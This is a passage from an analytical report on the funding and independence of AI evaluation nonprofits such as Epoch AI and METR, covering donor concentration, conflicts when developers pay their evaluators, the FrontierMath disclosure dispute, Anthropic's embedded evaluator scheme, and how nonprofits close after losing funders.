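Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It publishes a list of donors with dates and amounts, so an outsider can calculate both measures. These are the totals for each donor in November 2026:

| Donor | Gifts with a stated sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
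| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

The table lists eight donors to Epoch, but the squares of their shares sum to 0.914, which makes its funding about as concentrated as if it had 1.09 equal donors. Coefficient alone accounts for almost all of that sum. Counting Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as one donor, which would be fair, still gives 0.914. A single $22.7 million grant from October 2026 makes up 45% of the total, but Epoch's funding was already concentrated before then, and Coefficient's share would still be 93.5% without that month's gifts.

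The list leaves out gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences. These gaps probably don't affect the result much, because the missing gifts would have to total about $3.1 million to bring Coefficient's share below 90%. That total is more than all the other donors in the table gave together.

Contracts could matter more, but Epoch doesn't publish what its clients paid. They have included the EU AI Office, the investment firm Bridgewater and several developers, among them OpenAI, for which Epoch built FrontierMath. Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If contracts and other income had brought in nearly as much as the listed gifts, Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income would be about 48%. The true share is probably between 48% and 95.6%, and even at the low end Coefficient would be by far the largest known payer.

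The 95.6% is Coefficient's share of gifts to Epoch since June 2022, so its share of Epoch's income in any one year could be quite different.

### What dependence on a funder means

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that every organisation has to get money, staff and materials from others, and that whoever controls those resources gains some power over it. An organisation is more dependent on a supplier if the resource is important, if the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and if there are few alternatives.

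By these criteria, an evaluator with one big donor is very dependent. It needs money to pay its staff, the donor can refuse to renew the grant for any reason, and hardly anyone else could give as much. The donor can also influence the evaluator without making demands, because an evaluator that knows what its donor likes may choose projects accordingly.

The donor's power varies over time, though. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied who controls the resources behind twelve African AI evaluation projects. They counted charitable grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, because the provider could not withdraw them at will, but free credits from companies as only partly under its control. On this view, a large grant gives an evaluator independence until it runs out. But Adan and colleagues also consider institutional continuity,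 the ability to keep assessing models over time, a necessary part of independence, and an evaluator that may not exist next year lacks it even if it can publish anything this year.

Epoch's grants give it a lot of freedom while they last, because about 93% of the money it gets from Coefficient is general support. The rest, about $3.4 million, is labelled for particular purposes, such as computing or a tracker of data centres.

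### What studies of other nonprofits found

Researchers have studied for decades whether nonprofits are safer with several kinds of income. In 1991, Tuckman and Chang proposed four warning signs of financial trouble: low reserves, income from few sources, low administrative costs (which leave little to cut before services suffer), and low or negative operating margins.

*Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue* (Denison, Yan and Butler, 2019) reviews several later tests of whether these signs predicted closures, which had mixed results. Hager found in 2001 that the signs predicted the closure of some types of arts nonprofit but not others. In 2013, Gordon and colleagues compared the signs with a model for predicting corporate bankruptcy and found neither effective. They got better results with an expanded model that also considered commercial activities and whether the endowment was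 large enough.

There is better evidence that mixed income is steadier from year to year. Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that nonprofits had less volatile revenue if they relied more equally on earned income, investments and contributions, and more volatile revenue if they relied mainly on contributions. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, the study covered almost 300,000 American nonprofits from 1991 to 2003, and an organisation's size mattered more than how diversified its income was. Carroll and Stater measured how much revenue fluctuated, and only suggested that steadier revenue could help nonprofits last longer.

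The largest effect comes from a survey of non-governmental organisations in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?*, Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017) found that organisations with four or more types of revenue were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. This may be partly because financially healthy organisations find it easier to attract new kinds of income.

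Other studies suggest the opposite. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* followed 11,335 American emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their financial health. *Revenue diversification or revenue concentration?* found a negative effect among 372 Chinese social enterprises, although this was more than offset once total income was considered. *Funds' Diversification* (2019) describes a study of 501 New Jersey nonprofits around the financial crisis, where those with more diversified income reported more financial stress.

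Hung and Hager combined the results of these earlier studies in a meta-analysis. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, they call the findings "messy and conflicting". Researchers had studied different kinds of nonprofit and used different definitions of financial health, including growth, stability and survival. Hung and Hager also explain that diversification can do harm because each new source of income takes money, time and skills. A government contract, for instance, may need extra staff to write reports and still not cover the full cost of the work.

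Concentrated income may help a nonprofit grow. William Foster, a partner at the consultancy Bridgespan, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that 90% of nonprofits that reach $50 million get 90% of their money from a single source. Denison and colleagues report that Chikoto and Neely found faster revenue growth among nonprofits with concentrated income in the short term, but the reverse in the long term. In their own data, from 1998 to 2003, Denison and colleagues found that nonprofits with faster average revenue growth also had more variable growth. The correlation was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, perhaps partly because some organisations' revenue jumped enormously in one year, which raises both the average and the variation.

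#### Kinds of income are not the same as donors

These results are hard to apply to evaluators because the studies generally count types of income, such as donations, sales and investments. A nonprofit with one donor can get the same score as a nonprofit with a thousand. METR received 99.7% of its 2024 revenue as contributions, so its H by type of income is about 0.99, almost the maximum. Its H by donor would be lower, but we can't calculate it because METR's list of supporters doesn't give amounts. By a single source, Foster also means a type of income, such as government funding, so the successful nonprofits he describes may have had many separate donors or agencies paying them.

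Chikoto and colleagues show how much H depends on the way researchers categorise income. In their example, one imaginary nonprofit has income streams of $1, $49 and $50, and another has streams of $25, $25 and $50. Both have an H of 0.50 if the first two streams are merged, but the first has 0.49 and the second 0.375 if all three are counted separately. Using data on 103,701 nonprofits, they found that merging categories often made the relationship between concentration and financial health look weaker than it was.

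None of these studies directly measures how often a nonprofit closes after losing a donor who gave 90% of its money. Their results make it unlikely that an evaluator would become safe just by adding a sales department. They provide much less evidence about the value of a second large donor.

### The case for one committed funder

A single funder can be quite dependable. Epoch's first listed grant from Coefficient was $1.96 million in June 2022, and the one in October 2026 was almost twelve times as large. Coefficient has given it money every year since the first grant:

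| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 98.6% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98.1% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86.1% |
| 2026, to November | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 97.6% |

The other donors' gifts fell by more than half in 2026, while Coefficient's tripled. Coefficient's gifts fell by 42% in 2024, but this may only reflect when it made each grant. A funder that has watched an organisation for four years knows its work well and doesn't need convincing that the subject matters. It may also find it easier to renew a grant than to find a new organisation to fund. Coefficient says creating new organisations takes far more of its staff's time per dollar at first, although it thinks the effort can prove worthwhile later.

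A hypothetical evaluator with a single funder that has a 90% chance of renewing each year has a 10% chance of losing all its income in a given year. Another evaluator has five equal funders that decide independently, each with a 70% chance of renewing. It has a 47% chance of losing at least two of them, and with them at least 40% of its income. The first evaluator can usually plan ahead with more confidence, but it is more likely to lose everything, since the chance that all five funders leave the second in the same year is about 0.2%.

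That condition may not hold for AI safety funders, and shared advisers are only part of the reason. Coefficient expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, so a crash in AI stocks could leave many donors with less to give at the same time. Epoch invests some of its own money in semiconductor and AI companies, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most. In a crash, those investments would lose value just as its donors had less to give. AI safety organisations learned how quickly fortunes can disappear in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

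Foster agrees that relying entirely on one source is a bad idea, but thinks the first 5% or 10% of diversification helps most. Epoch's listed donors other than Coefficient provide 4.4% of its gifts, and contracts may well bring the share of its income from other sources above 5%. That money could cover a delayed payment or a small cut, but it couldn't replace Coefficient's funding. Coefficient's October 2026 grant alone was ten times the other listed donors' combined gifts since 2022. To match that grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would have to give Epoch about 65% of what it gave to all its AI safety grantees in 2025.

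## Can an evaluator take a developer's money and stay independent?

An evaluator can take a developer's money and still report honestly, but the payment gives it a reason not to. When a company pays for its own assessment, the arrangement is called "auditee pays", and it is common outside AI. Companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and most bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

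### How payment creates a conflict

An evaluator hired to test a developer's new model may find a serious problem. Reporting it could delay the release or alarm customers, and the developer can hire someone else next time. The evaluator's staff know this, and they can protect the next contract without lying, by spending less time on the area where they expect trouble or by calling a worrying result preliminary.

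Some invented numbers show when this pays. Say the contract is worth $2 million a year, and the developer has a 90% chance of renewing it after a reassuring report but only a 50% chance after a critical one. The critical report then costs the evaluator 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000, on average. Softening the report is also risky, because someone may find the problem later. If the chance of that is 5%, and discovery would cost the evaluator $10 million in lost business, the average loss is $500,000. The evaluator makes more money by softening. In general, honesty pays only if

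d × L > (p − q) × V

where d is the chance of discovery, L is the loss that discovery would cause, p and q are the chances of renewal after a reassuring and a critical report, and V is the value of the contract. If d rises from 5% to 20%, softening costs $2 million on average, and honesty is much the better choice. Reformers can therefore try to catch more bad reports, or they can stop the developer from deciding who gets the next contract.

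The formula leaves out conscience, and many people who test AI for dangers care more about getting the right answer than about keeping the contract. But the developer also chooses which evaluator to hire. Even if every evaluator reports exactly what it believes, some will use stricter methods than others, and the developer can keep hiring the lenient ones. After a few years, the lenient evaluators will have more money and staff.

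An evaluator can avoid the problem by refusing developers' money, but it then has fewer ways to survive. If it also refuses donations from developers' employees, it could lose large sums. Based on the average stock award reported for 2025, OpenAI's employees received about $6 billion in stock that year. If they donated 1% of it, they would give $60 million, not far below the commitments METR raised in its record six months. Most of that would go elsewhere, but a twentieth would still be $3 million.

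### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own assessor. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

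The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest to pick and pay their own auditors as before. The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plants had no control over it.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and took the same measurements again.
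- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

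The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary), with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants. This is the most encouraging result for AI evaluation, because the purpose of a truthful report is to get somebody to act on it.

#### How much of this was the payment?

In this trial, the researchers could not measure the effect of central payment alone, because plants under the new system got it together with random assignment of auditors and re-checks of their work. Only the accuracy bonuses started later. The fixed fee was also higher than what plants usually paid, which might have led even honest auditors to work more carefully.

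Under the formula above, paying auditors from a central pool might have done little on its own. Re-checks raise d, the chance of discovery. Random assignment removes the gap between p and q, because a plant that dislikes its auditor can't choose a more lenient one. If the pool had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, a strict auditor would still have lost work. The source of the money may therefore matter less than who picks the assessor.

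#### How far does it carry over?

The trial is good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and AI evaluators presumably do too. It is much harder to infer from the trial how large the effect would be for AI evaluators. Gujarat's auditors sold factories a cheap legal formality, and the regulator was their main reader. METR publishes for a large audience that includes hostile experts, and it would lose most of its value if they stopped believing it. An AI evaluator therefore probably starts from a better position than the Gujarat auditors, who missed about nine-tenths of the violations.

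On the other hand, a dishonest AI evaluation would be harder to catch. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit. An evaluator judging whether a developer's argument is convincing has no such limit, so a second evaluator could honestly disagree, and would need access to the same private data. Random assignment would also be difficult, because it needs a supply of interchangeable assessors and few organisations can currently do METR's work.

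### What METR refuses

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, but it only recently banned gifts from their employees. Its earlier rule, described in the appeal *FYI: METR is actively fundraising!*, let such gifts make up just under half of its funding. The appeal is undated, but a commenter referred to the Audacious Project's October 2024 award as "last year", which places the rule in 2025. By autumn 2026, METR was telling donors it could not accept any such gifts.

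The old limit would have let METR get 49% of its income from people whose wealth depended on the companies it was assessing. A report that hurt Anthropic's value might have made a whole group of donors poorer at once, even though no single engineer could have controlled METR with a donation. The new rule ends that problem with current employees, but it also makes METR turn away small gifts that could hardly have influenced anyone.

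METR has not tried to remove every conflict of interest. In the same appeal, it wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free model access as another example. Several developers let METR use their models for research even when it was not evaluating them. METR now promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its reports on companies. This is sensible, but disclosure does not remove a conflict, and readers still have to guess how cautiously to treat the report.

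### Epoch and the FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI sells work to developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and several projects for OpenAI. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients, and it uses any profit mainly to fund public research. Charging developers is an advantage over METR's approach, under which donors pay for work that some of the world's richest companies could easily afford.

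Epoch learned about the risks of taking a developer's money from FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. It hired mathematicians to write original problems and introduced the benchmark in November 2024, when the leading models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch did not mention in its announcement that OpenAI was paying for the work. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper around the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

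In January 2025, a user of the web forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Some might have refused to help a developer, or at least asked for different terms. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had promised Epoch verbally not to train its models on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise.

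Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, to check whether a model had merely learned the answers.

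When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. There were innocent explanations for what some people saw as a scandal: OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and on an earlier set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the benchmark or that Epoch changed a result to please OpenAI.

The damage came from Epoch's client requiring it to keep the funding secret. If people had known about the funding in November, they could have made up their own minds about the December score. Instead, Epoch had to defend a benchmark that was probably sound while admitting it had withheld a relevant fact about it.

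Epoch AI kept working with OpenAI but changed its terms for such work. It now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements that give industry access to its data. It names its clients and gives the year of each project, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the work will become public. It makes some exceptions on making work public, such as for sensitive consulting for governments.

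These questions cover publication better than money. An evaluator with complete freedom to publish can still worry about whether its client will return. Epoch invests in semiconductor and AI companies, which could include developers whose models it tests, but it does not name the stocks. One bad benchmark score would hardly affect a diversified portfolio, but Epoch benefits financially if the AI industry does well.

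METR's rule is easier for outsiders to understand and check. Epoch's rule allows it more sources of income, which it has a strong reason to want because nearly all of its listed gifts come from Coefficient. Epoch can afford to lose a contract with OpenAI as long as Coefficient supports it. An evaluator without such a donor would find it much harder to insist on editorial independence when negotiating with a developer.

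### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic tried paying one evaluator, Accenture's Faculty business, while METR covered its own costs. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that Faculty's work, which Anthropic announced on 18 September, includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year each if spread evenly. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's share will go to Accenture, but 2% of one year's investment would cover the base pay of METR's six embedded staff, even at the top of METR's advertised range.

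One of Anthropic's published conditions for a good evaluator is that it must not depend financially on the company it assesses. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* points out that this is in tension with Anthropic paying Accenture. Anthropic could reply that Accenture has enough other clients not to depend on it. Taken literally, then, the condition favours large consulting firms over small nonprofits, even though the firms have many more commercial interests that could compromise their independence.

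On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what should count as independence. They wrote that no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment or other reward should depend on the evaluator's findings. A fixed fee would meet this last condition, even though the developer can decide after reading the report whether to offer another contract. On a stricter reading, the next contract would count as a reward.

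Accenture may find it harder to meet the condition about other business. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic presented Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments deploy AI as an advantage. That experience is useful because Accenture has seen how customers use these systems. But Accenture also earns money when its clients adopt AI, so it could lose business if its evaluators' findings discourage them.

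#### Three levels of access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic set out how much its evaluators could see and publish. The scheme has three levels, which Reuters described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
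| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval but with possible redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | The same as at the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a trial review of the previous report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Clubic reports that newer partners start with less because Anthropic wants to see whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources.

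That is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it creates a new version of the contract problem. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review and would like better terms for its next one, so it has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic even if Anthropic doesn't pay it. In September, Anthropic promised embedded specialists access "comparable to an employee's", but in October METR was the only evaluator with that level of access.

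The terms for METR are much better. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on risks, incidents or company practices, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes Anthropic explaining that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. This warns readers if Anthropic abuses its power to redact.

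The embedded team still can't see some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak the architecture, although it tries to share such details when they are important enough. The rest of METR can't see what the embedded team sees, even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, so they can't easily check the team's judgement.

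These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks. The day before Anthropic announced the scheme, METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

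The scheme leaves out much of what was done in Gujarat. METR funds its own work, so Anthropic doesn't pay it, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and no outside body re-checks a sample of their work. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, which could provide some re-checking if the evaluators examine the same questions. Accenture's contract is non-exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and need not rely on Anthropic's opinion of it.

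### Can free access be withdrawn?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs access to its models. METR could pay the normal price to use public models, but unreleased ones aren't for sale. A developer that disliked a report could give METR less time with its next model, or none. In the formula, V would then be the value of access, and an evaluator whose reputation depends on testing the newest models might value that access more than any contract.

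METR depended more on developers in its early years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that developers had given it private access and computing credits for some informal trials, but that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. METR had no right to inspect new models and could test them only if the company allowed it.

Developers have also used access to influence the text of reports, at least in small ways. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from one report after OpenAI reviewed it, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that did not claim to be formal oversight. He is probably right about the cuts, but readers could not check, because only METR and OpenAI knew what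 the missing passages contained.

The terms have improved since then. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked the four participating developers for more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had involved. Having all four take part at once may have helped, because a developer that withdraws alone looks as though it has something to hide.

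In one case, METR also published an unwelcome finding and kept its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks from AI systems that automate AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people were using its model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic's overall argument missed a way AI research could speed up substantially.

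Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the highest level of access in its scheme, as one would hope from a developer that wants honest reviews. However, Anthropic had just publicly promised to bring in outside evaluators, and dropping the best-known one after a critical review would have looked terrible. It is harder to know how Anthropic would treat a little-known evaluator when the public was paying less attention. The scheme is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it.

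### Do METR's donors have a stake in Anthropic?

METR's rules deal with money from developers and their employees, but its critics are now more interested in its donors. Two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass published a long post on X claiming that METR ultimately relied on Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Facebook and Good Ventures. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested in Anthropic. Bass argued that their shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which in turn support METR. In that case, METR's donors would gain if its favourable reviews raised Anthropic's value. The post had nearly five million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but Protos did not check whether the claim was true.

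Protos cites reporting by Forbes that the couple moved Anthropic shares, amounting to at most 0.8% of the company, into a nonprofit in early 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. If a damning report reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, a stake of that size would lose about $77 million, more than all the commitments METR announced in August.

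Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself. Both replies reduce the suspicion of personal greed, but they don't fully answer the argument, because a foundation with more valuable shares can make more grants, and its staff presumably want to make them.

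The link from Moskovitz to METR is the weakest part of the claim. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient. Their money could still have reached METR through a pooled fund, or they could be among the "many others" METR thanks without naming, but these possibilities aren't enough to support Bass's description of METR as dependent on Moskovitz. Protos also puts METR's funding at $142 million a year by doubling six months of commitments, which treats money that may be spread over several years as regular income.

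Other links are easier to see, because METR's own list of funders includes organisations tied to two early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had taken part. METR credits Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. The list gives no amounts, and the two men may have sold or given away their shares since then.

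There are also personal ties, some of them indirect. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Many of Anthropic's staff came from the same movement as METR. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

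METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. No one has shown otherwise, but the accusation is about donors who invest in AI companies. METR's rule on gifts covers employees, and Moskovitz, Tallinn and Schmidt are outside investors. That rule would require METR to refuse $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic but allow it to accept $10 million from someone who owns $1 billion of Anthropic stock. The larger gift is far more dangerous if the worry is that donors might want a company to do well.

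Neither AFP nor Protos reports a case in which a donor asked METR to change a finding, and the critical review from May is some evidence that METR doesn't protect Anthropic. Most of these donors also give to METR because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a falsely reassuring report would defeat the purpose of their gift. That motive might make METR too alarmed about AI in general, which is another of its critics' complaints, but it isn't a reason for METR to favour Anthropic.

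METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing how much each large donor gave and whether that donor holds shares in a company METR assesses. Epoch already publishes the amounts. Refusing money from every shareholder would be more thorough but very expensive, because Good Ventures and Tallinn are behind two of the largest funders in AI safety. An evaluator that refused money from both, and from developers and their employees, would have few potential donors left.

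## How does the loss of a funder turn into a closure?

An evaluator that loses a big donor keeps running on its savings while it looks for another funder. Its survival depends mostly on whether those savings last until other funders decide. If it finds new money in time, the public may never hear that anything went wrong, but otherwise it has to lay off its staff.

### How long the savings last

An organisation's runway is the number of months it can keep going on the money it may freely spend:

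runway = unrestricted reserves ÷ (monthly spending − remaining monthly income)

A hypothetical evaluator spends $500,000 a month, or $6 million a year, somewhat less than METR spent in 2024. It has $3 million in unrestricted reserves and another $1 million that a donor gave for a new cybersecurity test. One foundation pays 80% of its costs, and other donors pay the rest. The foundation decides not to renew its grant.

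The other donors still provide $100,000 a month, so the evaluator has to take $400,000 a month from its reserves, and its $3 million would last 7.5 months. But it can't safely spend all of that, because if it closed, it would owe its staff for unused holiday and perhaps severance, and it would have to keep someone on to settle the bills. If it sets aside $1 million for an orderly wind-down, the remaining $2 million will last 5 months.

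The result depends heavily on how much of the budget the lost funder covered:

| Lost funder's share of costs | Monthly shortfall | Runway | Runway after setting aside $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 80% | $400,000 | 7.5 months | 5 months |
| 40% | $200,000 | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10% | $50,000 | 60 months | 40 months |

Halving the funder's share doubles the runway. An evaluator that loses a funder providing 10% of its income has more than three years to replace it, or it could cut its spending by a tenth and carry on indefinitely.

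The $1 million for the cybersecurity test may not extend the evaluator's runway at all. If the test needs new staff and equipment, the gift pays for those and the runway stays at 7.5 months. Counting all $4 million, which gives a runway of 10 months, is right only if the evaluator's existing staff were going to do the test anyway. The restricted money could then pay $100,000 a month of their salaries for ten months, and the unrestricted reserves would last just as long.

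The evaluator can also extend its runway by spending less. Suppose it halves its spending as soon as the foundation leaves. Ignoring severance pay, its shortfall drops to $150,000 a month, and the $2 million left after setting aside wind-down money lasts just over 13 months. If it waits three months before making the same cut, it will have spent $1.2 million, and the rest will last only another five months or so. The delay therefore shortens its total runway by about five months. A sensible director may lay people off early for this reason, even with a good chance of a new grant. But an evaluator with half its staff will find it harder to produce the work that would persuade a new funder.

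Few organisations publish their runway, but Forethought, an AI research nonprofit, does. *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives mid-December 2026 as the date when Forethought's money would run out on its baseline budget. Forethought asked for $2.4 million to continue on that budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. Hiring more researchers without the extra donations would have used up its money sooner, so a nonprofit's runway also depends on how much it chooses to expand. Forethought made its request about a year before its money would run out, which left it time to approach other funders if the first few refused.

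### When the answer comes too late

Suppose the invented evaluator loses its 80% funder on 1 January and has $1 million set aside, enough to last until the end of May. It spends January writing an application to another foundation, which takes four months to decide and one more to pay, so the answer comes at the end of May and the money at the end of June. If the evaluator's contracts require a month's notice, it has to tell its staff by the end of April that they are losing their jobs, a month before it gets the answer.

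The foundation might say yes in May, but by then some of the researchers will have accepted other offers. The evaluator could delay the notices and keep operating on its wind-down money, but if the foundation then said no, the evaluator might be unable to pay its staff what it owed them. An evaluator that had lost a 40% funder would have money until the end of October and could wait for the same decision without giving anyone notice.

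Something like this happened to AI Safety Support, a project run by an Australian charity that helped people enter the field with coaching, a newsletter and fiscal sponsorship. It applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks such as AI, and ran out of money while waiting for a decision. Its founder was burnt out by then. When he announced that the project was pausing indefinitely, he said he wasn't looking for funding, because even with a full grant he would not have wanted to be running it the next time it needed money. The charity kept supporting other projects.

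A few days after his announcement, the founder learned that the fund had taken so long to decide because it was short of money itself. It would already have rejected AI Safety Support if the project had been below its usual standard, so the delay was, if anything, a good sign. But a few weeks earlier, the founder had been talking to a wealthy individual who could have paid for the whole project for a year. This donor hesitated mainly because the fund had not decided, and assumed that it had plenty of money and must have found something wrong. A short email from the fund explaining its position might have secured the year's funding.

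#### The Center for AI Policy

In May 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the American Congress for AI safety laws, also hoped for several grants, but all of them would arrive too late. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal with unusually complete figures. CAIP had about $150,000 in cash and no guaranteed income, and it needed at least about $133,000 a month to operate. This gave it 1.1 months of runway, enough to pay its ten employees until the end of May and then cover their unused holiday and the cost of shutting down.

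He listed five places where significant money might still come from that year:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants for AI safety, would announce its decision in June.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not pay until September or October.
- The Siegel Foundation had not yet agreed to accept an application, and would pay towards the end of 2025 if it paid at all.
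- A private donor had pledged money to a partner charity that CAIP was setting up, but the American tax authority had not approved the charity.
- CAIP had just asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, where it was competing with dozens of others.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) would have needed about $530,000 more to cover June to September and stay open until a payment at the start of October. Even if all five funding sources had given close to the most it could reasonably hope for, the money would barely have covered the year's expenses. CAIP closed in 2025.

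Green-Lowe saw no good way to make the money last longer. Salaries and health insurance made up more than 90% of the budget, so cutting travel or office supplies would have saved little. Two lobbyists were covering all 535 members of Congress, and he argued that they could not do their jobs without the policy experts and organisers who supported them. Many evaluators would have similar trouble making cuts, since they need several kinds of expert for one test. A small team can lose only a few people before it has to give up whole kinds of work, so its director cannot reduce spending as gradually as the runway formula implies.

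He also denied that CAIP had planned badly. In 2024, donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, and he needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but one hour to raise the money for a year of that employee's salary. He chose the size of the team on that basis. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He has a point, since few small nonprofits could take a drop like that without cuts. But CAIP had reached its full size only in January 2025, and the best time to build reserves is when fundraising is easy. With six months of spending in the bank, or about $800,000, it could have lasted until the end of October and found out whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund would pay.

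### Why other funders said no

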